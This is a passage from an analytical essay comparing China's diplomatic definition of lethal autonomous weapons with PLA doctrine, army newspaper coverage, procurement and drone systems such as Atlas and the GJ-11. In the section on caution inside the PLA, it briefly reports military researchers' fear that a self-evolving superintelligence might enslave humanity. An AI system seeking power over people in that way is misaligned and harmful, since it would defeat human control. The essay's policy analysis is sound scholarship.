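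China's accounts of the leaders' previous meeting, in September, had been similar. According to Guangming Online's *Xi's state visit leads to new progress in constructive China-U.S. relationship* (2026), the foreign minister, Wang Yi, said that the two leaders had agreed to make good use of AI dialogue mechanisms and to prevent misuse of the technology. Asked about the Americans' use of "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence", a Foreign Ministry spokesperson replied that China respected the American wording and that all sides could discuss the matter further, according to Xinhua's *外交部发言人就人工智能问题答记者问* (2026). China had little to gain from being vague about that term, which suggests that some of its imprecision is diplomatic habit.

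Beijing's silence on the military part of the understanding is some evidence against the version of the ambiguity charge in which China mainly wants credit for restraint without giving anything up. Bessent had given Beijing an excellent opportunity to claim that credit, but Xinhua's report of the meeting left the military part out. The omission fits better with a government that prefers not to have a specific promise on record.

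## How the Chinese military writes about intelligent weapons

Critics of China's definition often compare it with what the People's Liberation Army (PLA) writes and builds, and conclude that the diplomats and the soldiers are saying different things. The comparison depends on which military texts they use, because the texts differ greatly in authority. An instruction from Xi Jinping binds the whole army, but an article by researchers at a military university is not binding, and a drone maker's brochure is mainly advertising.

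### Intelligentized warfare

Chinese military writers divide modern war into stages. Mechanized warfare relies on engines and armour, and informatized warfare relies on networks, sensors and precision-guided missiles. In intelligentized warfare, AI shapes weapons, command and operations. "Intelligentized" translates *zhinenghua*, which roughly means "making intelligent".

Xi gave the idea political backing in October 2017, in a speech to the Communist Party's 19th Congress. China Daily reported that the Party would "speed up development of intelligent military", and Kania translates the phrase as "accelerate the development of military intelligentization". Xi linked military intelligentization to joint operations and information networks, which cover far more than weapons. Three months before the speech, the government's AI development plan had called for using AI in military command decisions,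 war games and defence equipment.

The government returned to the subject in its defence white paper, the State Council Information Office's *China's National Defense in the New Era* (2019). The Jamestown Foundation's *The Chinese Military Reforms and Transforms in the "New Era"* translates the main sentence as saying that war is evolving faster towards its informatized form and that intelligentized warfare "is on the horizon". The government also gave a motive, warning of "technology surprise" and a widening technological gap that could leave China behind.

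Neither Xi's instruction nor the white paper's sentence settles whether a person must approve an attack. According to Kania, the Central Military Commission (the Party body that commands the armed forces) had not published a strategy covering such details as of 2020. Claims about "PLA doctrine" on autonomous weapons therefore tend to rest on less authoritative texts.

### What the PLA calls an AI weapon

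In 2011, three years before the UN talks began, the PLA's official dictionary of military terms defined an "AI weapon" as one that "utilizes AI to pursue, distinguish, and destroy enemy targets automatically". The table compares this definition with the American directive on autonomy in weapons and with China's list of five characteristics, read as requirements.

| | PLA dictionary, 2011 | US directive | China's UN list |
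|---|---|---|---|
| Term | AI weapon | Autonomous weapon system | LAWS (2018); unacceptable LAWS (2022) |
| Must the weapon use AI? | Yes | No | Not stated, but it must learn |
| Must it be impossible to stop? | No | No | Yes |
| Must it attack regardless of target? | No, it must distinguish targets | No | Yes |
| Must it learn beyond expectations? | No | No | Yes |

In the PLA's dictionary, an AI weapon picks out enemy targets, while a weapon on China's UN list kills indiscriminately. The two definitions therefore differ in more than breadth. Read literally, they imply that China would not ban a weapon that does what the dictionary describes unless it distinguished targets very badly.

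In 2018 Kania used the dictionary to show how much stricter the diplomats' definition was. The contrast has meant less since 2022, when China began using its list only to say which weapons states should prohibit, because a government can want to ban a small part of a category that its army defines broadly. Kania also cautioned that the PLA's thinking had probably changed since 2011.

Kania found that Chinese military strategists and scientists write about "AI weapons" or "intelligentized weapons" more often than "autonomous weapons", the term that diplomats negotiate over. This difference in vocabulary makes it easier to keep the military and diplomatic positions separate, because a PLA author can recommend an intelligentized weapon without considering whether it is a LAWS.

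Some military academics do use the diplomats' term, but they apply it more broadly than the diplomats do. Zhu Qichao directs a strategy institute at the PLA's National University of Defense Technology, where Long Kun was a master's student in 2019. With Chen Xi, they wrote *Drone Operations and the Nagorno-Karabakh Conflict*, a Chinese-language article about Azerbaijan's use of drones against Armenia. Its abstract refers to arms control talks on "lethal autonomous weapons systems such as drones with a certain degree of autonomy" (Zhu, Chen and Long, 2020), a usage that counts weapons armies already own as LAWS. The three write that the talks are progressing with difficulty while the success of drones speeds up an arms race among the major military powers.

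In *How Autonomous Weapons Will Transform Future War*, Zhu and Long (2019) had earlier reviewed *Army of None*, a book on autonomous weapons by the American analyst Paul Scharre. They saw its central question as whether machines should make life-and-death decisions on the battlefield, and they recommended the book while noting the limits of Scharre's position. These are the views of individuals, but they show that researchers inside the PLA could discuss autonomous weapons without adopting the Foreign Ministry's definition.

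### Human control in the army's newspaper

The *People's Liberation Army Daily* has more authority than an academic article because it is the official newspaper of the Central Military Commission. *China's Military Says AI Can't Replace Commanders. Xi Is Testing That* (Lim, 2026) reports a search of more than 145,000 of its articles from January 2018 to June 2026. The number of articles stating that a human commander keeps the final decision, or the responsibility for it, rose from 45 in 2018 to 153 in 2025.

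Most of that growth came from the newspaper's increased coverage of AI. Articles mentioning AI, intelligentization or unmanned systems rose from 967 to 2,513 over the same years, and the share that also stressed the commander's authority rose from just under 5% to about 6%. Still, the message did not become less common as enthusiasm for the technology grew. Lim counted keywords and nearby phrases instead of classifying each article by hand, so some of the 153 may make the point only weakly or not at all.

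The newspaper usually argues that only a human commander can bear the risks and responsibilities of war. Lim found this kind of operational language more than 20 times as often as language about Party control. *China and the Ethics of Military AI* (Carrozza and Sverdrup-Thygeson, 2026), by contrast, lists "Party-led human control" among the defining principles of the Chinese debate. It draws on official and academic sources as well as military ones, which may explain part of the difference. Lim also says that professional responsibility and Party control are hard to separate in an army that belongs to the Party.

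A commander can also keep final authority while giving machines a good deal of autonomy. According to Lim, the newspaper describes commanders who delegate limited autonomy to machines and keep the power to intervene. A commander might assign a group of drones an area and a type of target, then let them choose which vehicles to hit. This is close to what China's diplomats proposed for "acceptable" systems in 2022. Neither the newspaper nor the diplomats made clear whether a person must approve each target.

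Lim cautions that the newspaper's articles show which position the PLA has authorized in public, but not what officers believe or what engineers are building.

### Weapons shown, sold and tested

In 2020 Kania found no direct evidence that the PLA had formally fielded a weapon that fully met its own definition of an AI weapon, though some systems had comparable functions. Gerald Mako's survey *Compliance by Design III* (Lieber Institute, 2026) adds newer systems. The table separates what Kania and Mako report about each system from what its makers or sellers claim.

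| System | What is known | What is only advertised or planned |
|---|---|---|
| Air force swarm contest, announced April 2018 | The air force wanted to evaluate fully autonomous drone swarms | A contest is not a fielded weapon |
| GJ-1 armed drone, in service by 2020 | The air force used it for reconnaissance and precision strikes | Its designer called it "highly intelligent" and able to land itself in unexpected conditions |
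| Ziyan's armed drones | Kania thought they were probably what the US defence secretary had in mind in 2019 | Full autonomy, including targeted strikes |
| Wing Loong II and CH-4, sold abroad | Mainly remotely piloted, with some autonomy in navigation and basic targeting | Precision guidance under human control |
| Atlas drone swarm, shown March 2026 | Its maker demonstrated it with one operator directing up to 96 drones | Autonomous target discrimination, division of tasks and strikes |
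| GJ-11 stealth drone | In operational testing by June 2026 | A high degree of autonomy in navigation, electronic warfare and strike missions |

The swarm contest is good evidence of what the air force wanted in 2018 but little evidence of what it obtained. The contest was also meant to explore new ways of fighting with swarms.

Esper did not name a product in the 2019 warning about drone exports, and Kania identified Ziyan only tentatively. Mako wrote in June 2026 that the armed drones China had exported so far were not fully autonomous. The warning is more serious because, by Kania's count, Chinese companies had made over 90% of armed drone sales by 2020. If those companies develop an autonomous attack drone, many armies will be able to buy it.

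Atlas is the most relevant of the newer systems. One person cannot closely direct 96 aircraft, so software must control much of what they do. But keeping formation and avoiding collisions are different from deciding what to destroy, and the claim that the drones can distinguish targets by themselves comes from their manufacturer, the state-owned China Electronics Technology Group Corporation. A demonstration under conditions the company chose cannot show how well the drones would distinguish targets in a town, or against an enemy trying to deceive them.

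The PLA is buying AI on a larger scale than it was in 2020. Lim summarizes a March 2026 study in which Sam Bresnick, Emelia Probasco and Cole McFaul examined thousands of PLA procurement requests. They found that the PLA was developing prototypes for targeting, cyber operations, undersea tracking and advising commanders. Procurement requests are better evidence of intentions than advertisements, though they don't show that the products work.

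Kania's finding is therefore less current, but none of this evidence disproves it. Mako names no Chinese weapon in service that clearly chooses and attacks targets by itself. That may be partly because of secrecy and partly because autonomy is hard to see from outside. It also depends on what counts as AI. China's missile designers worked on automatic target recognition long before the current debate, and a missile that recognizes a ship and dives at it already does most of what the dictionary describes.

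### Caution inside the PLA

Chinese military researchers have written about the dangers of intelligent weapons. *The PRC considers military AI ethics* summarizes a list of concerns from Cai and colleagues, specialists at the PLA's Academy of Military Science. They asked who would be accountable if an intelligentized weapon destroyed a civilian target by mistake, and how to set rules for unmanned vehicles when an algorithm makes the choice. They also worried that a superintelligence that "can evolve itself" might enslave humanity.

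That last fear resembles evolution, the fifth characteristic on China's UN list. At least some Chinese military scientists appear to take this danger seriously, though including evolution in the definition may be a convenient way to exclude real weapons.

Chinese military writers also discuss more ordinary safety problems. Lim found about 340 articles in the army's newspaper that linked AI to the quality of its data, and the annual number rose from nine in 2018 to 77 in 2025. Some warned that a model trained on skewed data might direct fire at secondary targets. On the legal side, the Academy of Military Science held a conference on military uses of AI in September 2019, and some officers with legal training have argued for putting lawyers into the chain of command. But Kania judged that legal and ethical concerns were less prominent in Chinese military writing than in American debates. The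 PLA had no close equivalent of the US military's corps of lawyers.

The PLA's command culture may restrain its use of autonomous weapons more than its lawyers do. Kania argued in 2018 that the PLA, lacking a culture of trust, hesitates to give even its own officers much freedom to act and would be even more reluctant to give it to machines. Sacks (2023), in *A Framework for Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems Deterrence*, also argues that the PLA's theory of victory depends on controlling how a conflict escalates, and that a weapon that behaves unpredictably could start a fight Beijing did not want.

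But a leader who distrusts his officers can also have reason to rely on machines. By January 2026, according to Lim, five of the six people whom Xi had appointed to the Central Military Commission in 2022 were gone. The most recent were its senior vice chairman and its chief of joint staff, who were put under investigation. Bresnick and colleagues suggest that China's leaders may use AI to compensate for an officer corps they consider weak and inexperienced. Lim points out that the army's newspaper gives this idea almost no support. The idea also concerns software that advises commanders, not weapons that attack without them. Even so, it weakens the assumption that a leader who values control will always prefer people to machines.

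Kania expected the PLA to keep people "in" or at least "on" the loop in the near term, partly because the technology was unreliable. That reason will weaken as the technology improves. If human supervision slowed weapons so much that the PLA lost battles, it might reconsider that supervision, as any other army might.

### Whether the programmes contradict the diplomacy

Nobody has shown that the PLA is building a weapon that China's narrow ban would cover, and even Atlas has an operator. Kania's charge that China's diplomacy contradicts its intentions is therefore hard to sustain if taken literally. The Lieber Institute article of March 2026 makes a similar point as a criticism, saying that China's threshold leaves out many of the weapons China is developing.

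China's conditions for acceptable weapons are harder to meet, especially the requirement that people be able to suspend them at any time. A senior Chinese missile designer, whom Kania quotes, said that commanders would be able to control future cruise missiles in real time, give them extra tasks in flight, or use them in a "fire-and-forget" mode. A missile in fire-and-forget mode might choose its own target with nobody able to call it back. Such a missile would break China's own rule if China counted it as an autonomous weapon. China can avoid this problem by excluding missiles from the category, and in August 2026 its delegate asked the expert group for a change that would help do so.

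There is also little public evidence that Chinese manufacturers design weapons to meet these conditions. Mako found little documentation that the makers of export drones had designed them from the start with abort functions or automated ways to distinguish targets. The companies may have done so without publishing it, but buyers and foreign governments have no way to check.

China's programmes conflict more with its reputation as a supporter of a ban than with its 2018 position paper. Diplomats in Geneva could work out from the paper that the ban left room for autonomous swarms, but few members of the public would have read it.

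Scholars disagree about how deliberate China's ambiguity is. Qiao-Franco and Bode (2023), in *Weaponised Artificial Intelligence and Chinese Practices of Human–Machine Interaction*, trace China's ambivalence to groups with competing habits and aims. People working in the economy, science and technology, defence and diplomacy each develop their own sense of how much control humans should keep, and they pull the national position in different directions. Carrozza and Sverdrup-Thygeson, by contrast, treat ambiguity as a strategy for balancing international cooperation with national security. Both accounts could be partly right. Officials may inherit an ambiguous position from their colleagues' disagreements and then keep it because it is useful.

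The United States is developing similar weapons, and Mako compares the GJ-11 and Atlas with an American programme for drones that fly alongside crewed fighters. Both governments have kept their freedom to build such weapons. Washington defines autonomous weapons broadly but does not ban them, while Beijing supports a ban but defines the weapons it would cover so narrowly that it would barely restrict China. Kania found no clear evidence that the PLA was more inclined than other militaries to remove people from decisions. Sacks likewise thought both countries were hesitant to deploy fully autonomous lethal weapons, though China had been more ambiguous about its position. The United States has published a directive on autonomy in weapons. Kania knew of no Chinese equivalent in 2020, so outsiders have had to infer the PLA's rules from its newspaper, its researchers and its trade shows.
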